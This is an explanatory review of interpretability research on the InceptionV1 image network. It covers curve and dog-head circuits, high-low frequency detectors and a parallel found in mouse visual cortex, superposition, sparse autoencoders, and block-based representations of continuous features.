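The unit is active in about 11% of cases across ImageNet. To find out what activates it, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The team had drawn the images at random from each band of activation, so strong activations were as well represented as weak ones. Cammarata used four groups: curves at the unit's preferred angle, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from that angle, and no curve. The groups matched the activations well. Images with strong activations mostly showed clear curves, and those with the most negative values before the ReLU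 showed curves at the wrong angle.

This is a stricter test than looking only at the top images. But sampling images from every band also hides how rare strong activations are. 3b:379 is inactive or barely active most of the time, and many of the images that activate it weakly have no obvious curve.

The team therefore measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average output, or expected value. Suppose a unit outputs 0 at 89 of 100 positions, 10 at ten positions and 100 at one. The single strong activation supplies half of the total, although it occurs only 1% of the time. Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the average output of 3b:379.

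The remaining 45% came from images that Cammarata had put in the other two groups. The researchers suspected that many of these contained curves he had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see after-images and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. To check, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379 and made an optimised image from the result. Many of the optimised images showed a subtle curve. However, several of the units with large weights into 3b:379 are curve detectors, so an image of their contributions will tend to show a curve even if they responded to something else.

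The unit may also miss many curves. According to the labels, most images with a curve activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers gave no figure for the share of curves it detects, because images with little or no activation are so common that a few labelling errors among them would badly distort it. The evidence that a strong activation indicates a curve is therefore much better than the evidence that a curve will produce a strong activation.

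Drawn curves gave the researchers more control. Some simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The unit also responded to angles when one of the two lines matched the direction of its preferred curve and, as one would expect from a curve detector, the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

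The drawings also showed that changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. Edge detectors as early as the second layer were similarly fragile. "Curve detector" is a good description of how the unit behaves over many images, but the unit may not respond that way to a particular one.

The more detailed study found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles the curve detectors cover, although *Zoom In* describes the detectors as covering every angle. Units that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors.

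### How the network builds a curve detector

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers. Those in mixed3a respond to curves at their preferred angle, but also weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The detectors in the next layer, mixed3b, don't have this fault, and the weights suggest why.

A detector in mixed3b receives a 5 by 5 grid of weights from each unit in mixed3a. When both units prefer the same angle, the large positive weights themselves form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. When the earlier unit prefers the opposite angle, the weights along the curve are negative. Here is a smaller grid with invented numbers, for a detector of arches:

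```
from the early arch detector        from the early bowl detector

-0.2   1     1     1    -0.2         0  -1  -1  -1   0
 1    -0.2  -0.2  -0.2   1          -1   0   0   0  -1
-0.2  -0.2  -0.2  -0.2  -0.2         0   0   0   0   0
```

If the early arch detector outputs 1 at the five positions along an arch and 0 elsewhere, the later detector's sum is 5. If a texture of small arches covers the whole image, the early detector outputs 1 everywhere, and the sum is 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3. If the early bowl detector is active at the same five positions instead, the sum is −5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The later detector therefore responds most strongly to one long arch made of short pieces that all bend the same way.

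The other curve detectors have almost the same weights, rotated to match their angle. Olah's team called this pattern "equivariance". It saves a great deal of work, because someone who understands one of the detectors largely understands them all.

The real weights are less tidy than this account suggests. In InceptionV1, a small intermediate layer sits between the units of mixed3a and those of mixed3b. The researchers multiplied the weights into and out of this layer to get a single grid, which ignores the ReLU between them. They also found many small weights they could not explain. After the multiplication, a curve detector in mixed3b has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 weights from mixed3a, so even small ones could matter if they add up.

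The hand-written network is partly a check on this. Olah wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, from simple edges up to curves. He based the weights only on the team's account of how the circuit works and did not copy the learned ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-written units responded much like the learned units to drawn curves over a range of angles and radii.

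This shows that the procedure the researchers described is enough to detect curves, since a vague or mistaken account would probably have produced a network that didn't work. InceptionV1 may also use its curve detectors for other things. The copy handled colours and textures less well than the original, and some of the small weights that the researchers could not explain may help with these.

### Dogs facing left and right

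Circuits in later layers combine features that are easier to name. One four-layer circuit detects dog heads. Over three layers, it has two mirrored sets of units, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, with negative weights between the sets. In the last layer, some units receive positive weights from both sets, so they respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this "unioning over cases".

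A simplified version shows the effect of the negative weights. Let L and R be the evidence for a head facing left and for one facing right:

```
              left unit      right unit     final unit
 L    R       ReLU(L - R)    ReLU(R - L)    left + right
 1    0           1              0               1
 0    1           0              1               1
 1    1           0              0               0
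```

The final unit responds to either kind of head, but not to conflicting evidence for both. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts would therefore activate it less than a properly arranged head. The team was surprised that training produced this, since a network could also classify many dogs by their parts, regardless of arrangement. In InceptionV1, the final units also have more direct connections to some of the parts, so they are less strict than the units in this example.

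The positions of the weights are also consistent with this interpretation. A left-facing "head with neck" unit has positive weights for a head only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the areas with positive weights extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snout ends up in the same place.

*Zoom In* argues that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described one such edit, in which removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. This supports the idea that the network handles the two directions separately, since removing a unit that served both would have affected the classification of animals facing either way. But removing a whole unit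 tests only whether the network relies on it. To test the proposed wiring, researchers would have to change particular weights, such as those through which one set inhibits the other, and check whether a jumble of dog parts then activates the final unit.

### A feature nobody expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes units that the researchers had not expected and that puzzled them at first. This makes it less likely that they found the units because they went looking for them, as people might with curve and dog detectors.

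Spatial frequency measures how quickly an image varies from place to place. Fur has high frequencies and a blurred background has low ones. In mixed3a, the team found 15 units that respond to high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other, each at its own angle. The photographs that activate them typically show something sharp in front of a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. One unit also responded to the brushed metal of a music player next to its smooth screen, where the texture changes but there is no edge of an object.

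The researchers tested the units with artificial images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the angle of the boundary and the difference between the patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and the 15 together covered the full circle.

Schubert and colleagues examined the weights from the layer below to see how the network builds these units. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few simple patterns. Two patterns captured the main structure, each corresponding to a group of units in the lower layer. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of angle. All the high-low detectors used the same two groups and differed mainly in where they placed the positive and negative weights.

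Take a detector with a weight of 1 for fine detail on the left and −1 for fine detail on the right, and the reverse for smooth areas:

| Left | Right | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Smooth | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Smooth | Fine | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| Fine | Fine | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Smooth | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |

The unit activates only when the image changes from fine to smooth in the right direction. The two patterns could have been artefacts of the factorisation, so the team also tested each group with single-frequency images. The groups responded as their labels predicted. At least one unit did not fit neatly. It responds to contrasts between textures, so the network could have used it to find the boundary directly, but the weights connect it in the same way as the detectors of fine detail.

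In the next layer, the high-low detectors contribute mainly to units that detect the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the largest weights from them, eight detect boundaries of some kind. These units usually have similar weights for both directions of change, so they respond whichever side is blurred. They combine this input with other evidence, such as edges and differences in colour. In some units, negative weights from the high-low detectors instead favour areas where an object continues without a break.

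### Units with several meanings

The units described so far each have one meaning. Unit 4e:55, the mixed4e unit whose diverse images had shown both animals and cars in 2017, is polysemantic. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. This is evidence against the possibility, which Olah and colleagues considered, that the unit detects one subtle shared feature, such as a shape common to cat faces and cars.

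The weights of a polysemantic unit are hard to interpret. Suppose one unit detects only wheels, another detects only cars, and the weight from the first to the second is 0.5. This weight means that wheels are evidence for cars. If each unit instead had five meanings, the same weight would connect every meaning of the first to every meaning of the second, making 25 connections. The network can't adjust one of these connections without changing the others. Some may be useful and others merely side effects, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

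The weights also contain a clue to why polysemantic units form. One unit in mixed4c detects cars, with positive weights for windows at the top of its field of view and for wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car unit.

This is an important observation, because it rules out the simplest explanation for polysemantic units, which is that the network can't tell the two things apart. InceptionV1 had already separated cars from dogs and then mixed them together again. Olah's team named this superposition, and suggested that it saves units for more important tasks. For example, two units could store three features:

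```
            unit 1   unit 2
poodle        1        0
boxer         0        1
car           1        1
```

A later layer can recover each feature if only one is present. If a poodle and a boxer appear together, their sum is (1, 1), which looks the same as a car. The arrangement therefore works well only for things that rarely appear together. Layers with many units can represent more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

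In 2020 this was an explanation based on one example, and the team had not measured how common superposition was. Superposition still has serious consequences for the circuits approach. *Zoom In* names polysemantic units as a major obstacle, and proposes either to "unfold" a network into one with purer features or to train networks that don't form such units. In his talk, Olah also asked whether some features might go unnoticed because each is only a small part of many units. If so, studying units one at a time would miss them. Both warnings were in writing before the circuits approach had moved to transformers, so they count as predictions of the problem, though not of its solution.

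### How much of the network did they explain?

By the time of Olah's talk, the team had studied thousands of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units. They thought they understood about 3,000 of them quite well, including around 80% of the units in the early layers. No earlier project had examined a single vision network in such detail.

These figures are the researchers' own judgments about units rather than circuits. A person can understand what two units respond to without knowing why the weight between them has a particular value. In the same talk, the speaker says that no human understands any non-trivial neural network, and invites others to try to understand one completely.

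*Zoom In* mentions thousands of hours spent on individual units. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. They say that the basic function of a family of units is often clear at a glance and that most of the time went into checking and refining the account, so a rough description could take much less time. But the early layers are also the easiest part of the network, with many rotated copies of the same few features. A method that takes months for ten units can't cover a large network unless someone automates it, and the team listed this as an open problem.

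*Zoom In* presents examples that its team found illustrative, and singles out the dog-head circuit as particularly interesting. Readers can't tell how many other circuits the team examined and couldn't make sense of. InceptionV1 may also be easier to interpret than other networks, since it later scored highest in Zimmermann's automated test of interpretability. The paper is therefore much stronger evidence that some circuits are understandable than that most are.

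Some researchers had argued that image classifiers rely mostly on textures, or on patterns too faint for people to notice, and that apparent object detectors have been misinterpreted. The curve and high-low frequency detectors are strong evidence against the view that nothing inside a network has a clear meaning. They are weaker evidence that a network detects objects, because curves and changes in frequency are local patterns. The dog-head circuit bears more directly on that question, but it was tested less thoroughly.

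Olah and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They suggested judging interpretability as a natural science, by whether its claims about a network are true and falsifiable, and not only by benchmarks or user surveys. Claims about small circuits meet that standard well because anyone with the weights can check them, though each covers very little of the network. The team hoped that enough small claims would eventually add up to an account of the network's behaviour, but had not shown that they would.

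### The same features in other networks

The evidence for universality was weaker, and in 2020 the team described it as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on places instead of ImageNet. Earlier researchers had shown that different networks often contain units with highly correlated activations. Olah and colleagues thought this was suggestive but not conclusive, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector may be highly correlated without being the same feature.

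A stronger test is whether different networks build a feature in the same way. Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, at 29% to 33% of the way through each network. They then factorised the weights leading into the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet. Each time, they recovered one pattern for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, with the positive and negative areas swapped between the two. These networks had no small intermediate layer at that point, which answers the possible objection that this layer alone might have produced such tidy patterns in InceptionV1.

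*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) provides some independent support. Probes trained to recognise high-low frequency images were most accurate in the middle layers of a network and less accurate near the start and end. Probes for snakes became steadily more accurate towards the output, as expected for a concept taken from ImageNet's categories. These results fit the idea that networks compute the high-low feature as an intermediate step. But a probe can combine many units, so its accuracy doesn't show that a network has dedicated detectors.

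All of this concerns simple features in convolutional networks trained on photographs. Olah mentioned networks trained to play Atari games as a possible exception, because they seemed largely to lack meaningful features. The team had no comparable evidence from other networks for complex features, such as the two mirrored sets of dog units. ImageNet includes so many breeds of dog that a network trained on other images might not develop these units.

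### High-low frequency detectors in mice

*Zoom In* also mentions a bolder test of universality, which is to find in brains a feature that was first seen in artificial networks and that biologists did not know about. The paper calls this potential result extremely strong evidence for universality and reports that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. This was a prediction, published in March 2020, but a cautious one that did not specify an animal, a brain area or what would count as success.

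Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process images. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used this network to optimise 20 images to be as different as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at or above 85% of the response to the best image. This method is much the same as feature visualization with a diversity term.

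The researchers then showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the responses averaged 75% of the response to the best image, not far below the prediction. For many neurons, the images had two parts. One part always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. When the team built new images with this structure, the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the original set, compared with only 31% for images with texture throughout.

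The two parts also differed in frequency. About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the textured part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the opposite. To test whether this difference helps detect boundaries, Ding and colleagues took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes. For 99.1% of neurons, the best image contained a boundary. The stripes on its two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The results for striped images are the model's predictions, since the mice did not see those images.

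Ding and colleagues write that their result closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. A draft from the previous year, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), went further, suggesting that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems. The more careful wording is better because the match is only partial. InceptionV1's detectors respond to low frequencies in general on one side, where the mouse neurons prefer a specific pattern. When the researchers replaced that pattern with random patches of photographs, the response fell to 55%.

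The comparison may also be circular, because the optimised images came from a convolutional network, which might favour the features that such networks usually learn. The responses of real neurons make this less likely, as do the similar images produced by a different model architecture. Ding and colleagues set out to find which changes to an image a neuron tolerates, and compared their results with InceptionV1 afterwards, in the discussion. The mouse results support the prediction in its broad form, since many neurons in the mouse's visual cortex prefer fine detail on one side and coarser detail on the other. Whether they get this preference from the same kind of circuit is unknown. The team traced connections between some of the neurons, but used them to study tolerance, not to look for separate inputs for high and low frequencies.

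## Reanalysing InceptionV1 with superposition theory and sparse autoencoders

In 2020, the case for superposition rested on one example, a car feature that InceptionV1 had spread across units for dogs. Nobody knew when a network would store features this way, or how to separate them. Elhage and colleagues developed a theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and other researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover the hidden features. In 2024, Gorton applied SAEs to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that the original team had missed. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argued that the old and new curve detectors are all fragments of one continuous structure.

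### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into fewer numbers h, and tries to reconstruct the list:

```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
```

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. In the training data, a feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, and errors on important features count for more.

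Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five features with only two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

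Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and that every direction has length 1:

```
feature                   1      2      3      4      5
Wᵀ h                     1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31
with a bias of -0.31     0.69   0     -1.12  -1.12   0
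after ReLU               0.69   0      0      0      0
```

The overlaps make features 2 and 5 look slightly active, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. The bias lowers them to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values. The bias also lowers feature 1 to 0.69, but the network can compensate by making its directions longer. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, it returns feature 1 as 1 and the others as 0. However, it would then return a true value of 0.5 as only 0.28. The trained networks therefore use a slight bias and leave some interference.

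The pentagon fails when certain features are active together. For example, the directions for features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2. With the bias of −0.31, the network then returns 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two that are present. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only 2.3% of cases, but this rises to 81% if each is active half the time. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for rare features. It also needs the ReLU, since without it a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

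A researcher who examined the two hidden units one at a time would see this:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Both units look polysemantic, although the network stores five separate features. Rotating the axes wouldn't help, because two axes can't line up with five directions. Deleting features one by one doesn't work either, because removing feature 1's direction sets the first column to zero, which leaves features 2 and 3 pointing the same way. Methods that remove a concept by projection, such as P-ClArC, can therefore damage other concepts.

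Larger toy networks also arranged their features in regular shapes, such as triangles and tetrahedra. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features settle into evenly balanced arrangements once they use up all available dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes might be partly specific to toy networks, though they expected superposition itself to occur in real ones. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research reproduced the basic results, and the Redwood group found that the amount of superposition depends heavily on the activation function.

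The toy network computes h = Wx, so every feature it stores has to be a direction. It can show how a network would pack directions together, but not that real networks such as InceptionV1 represent concepts as single directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Elhage and colleagues considered training networks without superposition, but expected such networks to perform worse. The alternative was to keep the network unchanged and search its activations for the directions that represent features. This is a form of sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s to model vision. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported a first test. They generated data from known features, and a sparse autoencoder recovered those features almost exactly.

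An SAE rewrites a layer's activations a in terms of a longer list of features f:

```
encoder:  f = ReLU(W a + c)
decoder:  â = b + f1 d1 + f2 d2 + ... + fn dn
loss:     |a - â|²  +  λ (f1 + f2 + ... + fn)
```

The encoder estimates how strongly each feature is present, and its ReLU sets most of these estimates to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d1, d2 and so on, each multiplied by its feature's estimated strength. The constant b is what the decoder outputs when no feature is active.

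The first term of the loss penalises errors in reconstructing the layer's activations. With this term alone, the SAE could copy every unit without learning anything useful, because it has more features than the layer has units. The second term penalises the total strength of the active features, which encourages the SAE to use few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The pentagon shows how the penalty determines which description the SAE uses. When only feature 2 is active, the hidden activations are (0.31, 0.95). An SAE that has learned all five directions can rebuild this vector exactly as 1 × d2 or as 1.62 × d1 + 1.62 × d3. The penalty is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so it favours the first, which is correct. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a strength of 1, the penalty still favours describing the result as 0.62 × d2, which is wrong.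 The SAE therefore relies on features being rare, as the toy network does.

Doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength would halve the SAE's penalty without changing its reconstruction, so researchers either fix the lengths or include them in the penalty. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is lowest when the estimated strength is 1 − λ/2. A variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each input.

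Unlike TCAV, an SAE needs no example images of a concept. It produces a list of unlabelled directions, and someone still has to work out what each one means.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, from the first convolution to mixed3b. Each SAE had more features than its layer had units, from twice as many in the first layer to eight times as many in the last two. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with strong activations because most positions show background and activate the layer only weakly. Each SAE trained on five billion of these activations, counting repeats.

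Gorton interpreted the features using optimised images and photographs sampled at random from ten bands of activation. For the curve features in mixed3b, Gorton also used drawn curves like those of the original team. Some of these features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded most strongly to angles between those the known units prefer.

The new curve features look like the kind Olah had worried about in 2020, which go unnoticed because each is spread over many units. Gorton also examined mixed3b:359, one of the units that respond to curves at two angles. The SAE split it mainly into three features, two that each detected one of the curves and a third that still detected both.

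Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake by the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature's strongest activations shrank and those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion but also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

Other units also split into parts that were easier to interpret. Unit mixed3b:376 responds to boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side. The SAE separated it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both at the same angle. A unit in the second layer that Olah's team could not classify split into features for colour contrast, brightness gradients at various angles, and more complex patterns.

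Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and offers these results as examples, without measuring how typical they are. There is also less evidence for the new curve detectors than for the original ones, because Gorton did not trace the weights that produce them or test what happens when they are removed. A larger set of directions could fill the gaps even if the network had no separate detectors there. For example, if two units prefer curves at 0° and 60°, a direction that weights them equally may respond most strongly at 30°.

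### Features spread across branches

In each InceptionV1 module, the filters of each size form a branch. The circuits team found in 2021 that branches specialise. In mixed3b, for example, the curve detectors were concentrated in the 5×5 branch. Gorton therefore trained the SAE for mixed3b on that branch alone to save computing power, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best.

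A later SAE trained on all of mixed3b showed this expectation was largely wrong. No feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch, and even the most specialised had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but many other features were spread over several branches. In a preliminary test on mixed5b, near the output, most features were spread across branches. The curve features from the first SAE remain valid, but an SAE trained on a single branch will miss part of what the layer represents.

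Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, with one SAE for each whole layer. These were TopK SAEs with 32 active features per position and 16 times as many features as units. Bozoukov chose this design, and reused the encoder's weights in the decoder, to reduce the number of dead features, which never become active and are common in ordinary SAEs.

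The examples suggest that the 5×5 branches specialise in different things at different depths. In mixed4a, the branch's features responded to complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, they responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they responded more to particular kinds of animal. Colour features in mixed4d were mostly in a branch with 1×1 filters.

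The specialisation is only partial. In mixed4d, between 40% and 60% of a typical animal feature lay in the 5×5 branch, compared with the 25% that an even spread over the four branches would give. Bozoukov chose the examples to illustrate a trend and did not survey every feature, so the study doesn't show how common the pattern is.

Bozoukov also traced a small circuit by ablating a feature's closest match among the activations and finding what changed most in the next layer. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b led to one for animal faces in mixed4c, which led to features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles the way InceptionV1's dog-head circuit combines left-facing and right-facing heads. Ablation is an intervention, but a single traced path without a comparison can't show whether the network depends on that path.

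### Why an SAE divides a continuous quantity

A curve can have any angle, and a full turn brings it back to the angle where it started. A network could therefore represent the angle as a circle in two dimensions, where a curve at angle θ has the activations (cos θ, sin θ). Researchers call such a continuous shape a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

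An SAE can describe the circle with four directions, pointing right, up, left and down. A curve at 45° then needs 0.71 of "right" and 0.71 of "up", a total of 1.41. A fifth direction at 45° would need only 1. Because the loss penalises the total, adding directions around the circle always helps:

| Directions around the circle | Gap between them | Highest total needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
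| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.02 |

An SAE with more features available can therefore find more curve detectors in the same network, which is called tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that tiling a circle lowers an SAE's loss slightly, and warned that it may use up features that could have represented rarer concepts.

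Tiling need not lose information, since an SAE that reconstructs the activations well also preserves the circle. But the circle is hard to see when a researcher inspects features one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling may also explain why two SAEs trained on the same network often find different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle.

### Blocks of directions

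Fel and colleagues, who include Nick Cammarata from the original curve study, replace single directions with blocks. A block is a small set of directions that the method switches on or off together. The version they used on InceptionV1 works like this:

```
for each block g:   z_g = γ D_g a
keep the k blocks whose z_g is longest, and set the others to zero
rebuild:            â = sum of D_gᵀ z_g over the blocks kept

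D_g = the block's directions, at right angles to each other
γ   = one learned scaling factor, the same for every block
```

Training only minimises the error in the rebuilt activations, since the limit of k active blocks already keeps the description sparse. The numbers within an active block can take any value, positive or negative, without a penalty. In a block with two directions and a γ of 1, a curve at 0° gives (1, 0), one at 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), and one at 180° gives (−1, 0). The length is always 1, which indicates that a curve is present, and the position gives its angle. The training objective therefore does not favour splitting the circle of angles into separate features.

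Fel and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 128 known factors. Half were single directions, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each example was the sum of four factors. For each factor, they measured the fraction of its variance that the best-matching block reconstructed. This fraction averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 for three block methods and 0.53 for an ordinary SAE. The best possible score, with the true factors known, was about 0.99.

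The test favours blocks because Fel and colleagues built the data to fit their assumptions. They also allowed the SAE only as many directions per factor as the factor has dimensions, so an SAE that divided a circle into ten slices would score badly even if the ten slices together rebuilt the circle perfectly. The result shows that SAEs split such factors up, but it doesn't show that they lose half of the information.

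They also compared the methods on the vision model DINOv3 by how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Suppose a method has 100 blocks of three directions and two blocks are active. Naming the active blocks takes about 12 bits, while naming six active directions out of 300 takes about 40. But larger blocks need more bits to specify the position inside each one. With the method described above, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. With another version, the best size was between one and three, so ordinary single directions were sometimes as good.

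A test with computer-generated scenes offers more direct evidence that a block can match a real continuous quantity. Fel and colleagues moved a virtual sun around twelve 3D objects and looked for blocks in DINOv3 that varied with the light. For all twelve objects, the length of one block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. They selected this block because it matched the lighting, but a chance match would be unlikely to hold for every object.

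### One block for every curve

On InceptionV1, a single block remained active for drawn curves at every angle. Fel and colleagues had given it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, to see how it would use them. They turned the curves through 360° and split the block's changing output into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

| Mode | Repeats every | Share of the block's variance | Share in the layer's raw response |
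|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 59% | 44% |
| 2 | 180° | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 120° | 12% | 17% |

The three modes account for 89% of the block's variance. The first distinguishes all angles. The second is the same for a curve and that curve rotated by 180°, which may explain why some early curve units respond to both.

Fourier modes can describe any repeating signal, so Fel and colleagues checked whether their method had created the higher modes. When they gave the block an input containing only the first mode, the output did too. When they added random noise, the second and third modes each accounted for 0.04% of the variance. The higher modes therefore come from InceptionV1, and the layer's raw response contains even more of them than the block does.

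Higher modes would also make narrow curve detectors possible. A unit that follows only the first mode responds in proportion to cos θ, where θ is the angle from its preferred orientation, so at 45° it still responds at 71% of its peak. A unit that adds the three modes equally responds in proportion to cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ, which falls from 3 at the preferred orientation to 0 at 45°. Shifting the waves gives an equally narrow detector for any other orientation.

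This is why Fel and colleagues say that units and SAE features both split one structure into pieces. They argue that each curve unit responds to a limited range of angles on the same loop, and each SAE feature responds to a different range. On this view, the gaps between the original units are angles that no unit prefers, and the extra SAE features cover those angles without adding anything new.

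However, the measurements are also consistent with a set of separate detectors. Ten narrow curve detectors, evenly spaced around the circle, would also produce a closed loop with higher Fourier modes. The test with noise rules out chance, but it can't distinguish one continuous structure from a well-organised group of separate detectors, because both descriptions predict the same activations. Describing the detectors as a single continuous block is simpler, since it replaces a long list of angles with one object. But the individual units are also a real part of the network, because InceptionV1 applies its ReLU to each of them separately.

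### Are features still directions?

*Zoom In* claimed that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions. Elhage and colleagues defended a similar view, arguing that because most of a network's computation is linear, a later unit can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network reliably dedicates a unit to. This definition works for "dog" but gives no definite answer for the angle of a curve, because a larger network could always divide the angles more finely.

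The circuits team's measurements of the curve units and their weights don't depend on how we count features, so they still stand. What changes is the interpretation of some of the findings:

| Finding | If each direction is a feature | If the angle is one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ten curve units in mixed3b | Ten features | Ten readings of the same angle |
| Gaps between their angles | Missing detectors | Angles that no unit prefers |
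| The same weights, rotated for each unit | Ten copies of one circuit | One circuit sampled at ten angles |
| A unit for cat faces and car fronts | Superposition | Superposition |

Superposition is still needed to explain why a neuron responds to both cats and cars, because no continuous quantity connects the two. The theory of Bhalla and colleagues includes superposition, since the blocks that represent features must overlap when their dimensions add up to more than the layer has. It also keeps the assumption that a layer adds its features together. In this theory, a feature represented by a single direction is the simplest case, because it can vary only in strength. The first claim of *Zoom In*, that features correspond to directions, is therefore too narrow for curves but may still be right for many other features.

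Curves at all angles average to (0, 0), the centre of the circle, so the difference of means gives no concept vector for "curve" in that plane, just as it gave none for Crabbé and van der Schaar's striped animals. A concept activation vector could still represent curves at one angle, but moving an activation further along it would leave the circle instead of turning the curve.

### Evidence from interventions

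The evidence for the curve block in InceptionV1 is only observational, because Fel and colleagues recorded how it responds to curves but did not test how changing it affects later layers. They did intervene in SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a picture of a pretzel, set the pretzel block to various values that occur in practice, and got different pretzels. They did the same for hats, men and coffee. The pictures show that a block can control variation within a concept, but Fel and colleagues did not measure how this compares with steering along SAE directions.

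Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, removed SAE directions from six other vision networks, including a ResNet. They made pairs of collages from small photographs and removed a shared concept from the representation of one collage in each pair. This reduced the measured similarity in 86% to 95% of pairs, depending on the measure and on how many photographs differed. The directions therefore contain information that affects similarity, but the experiment did not test how a network uses them to classify an image.

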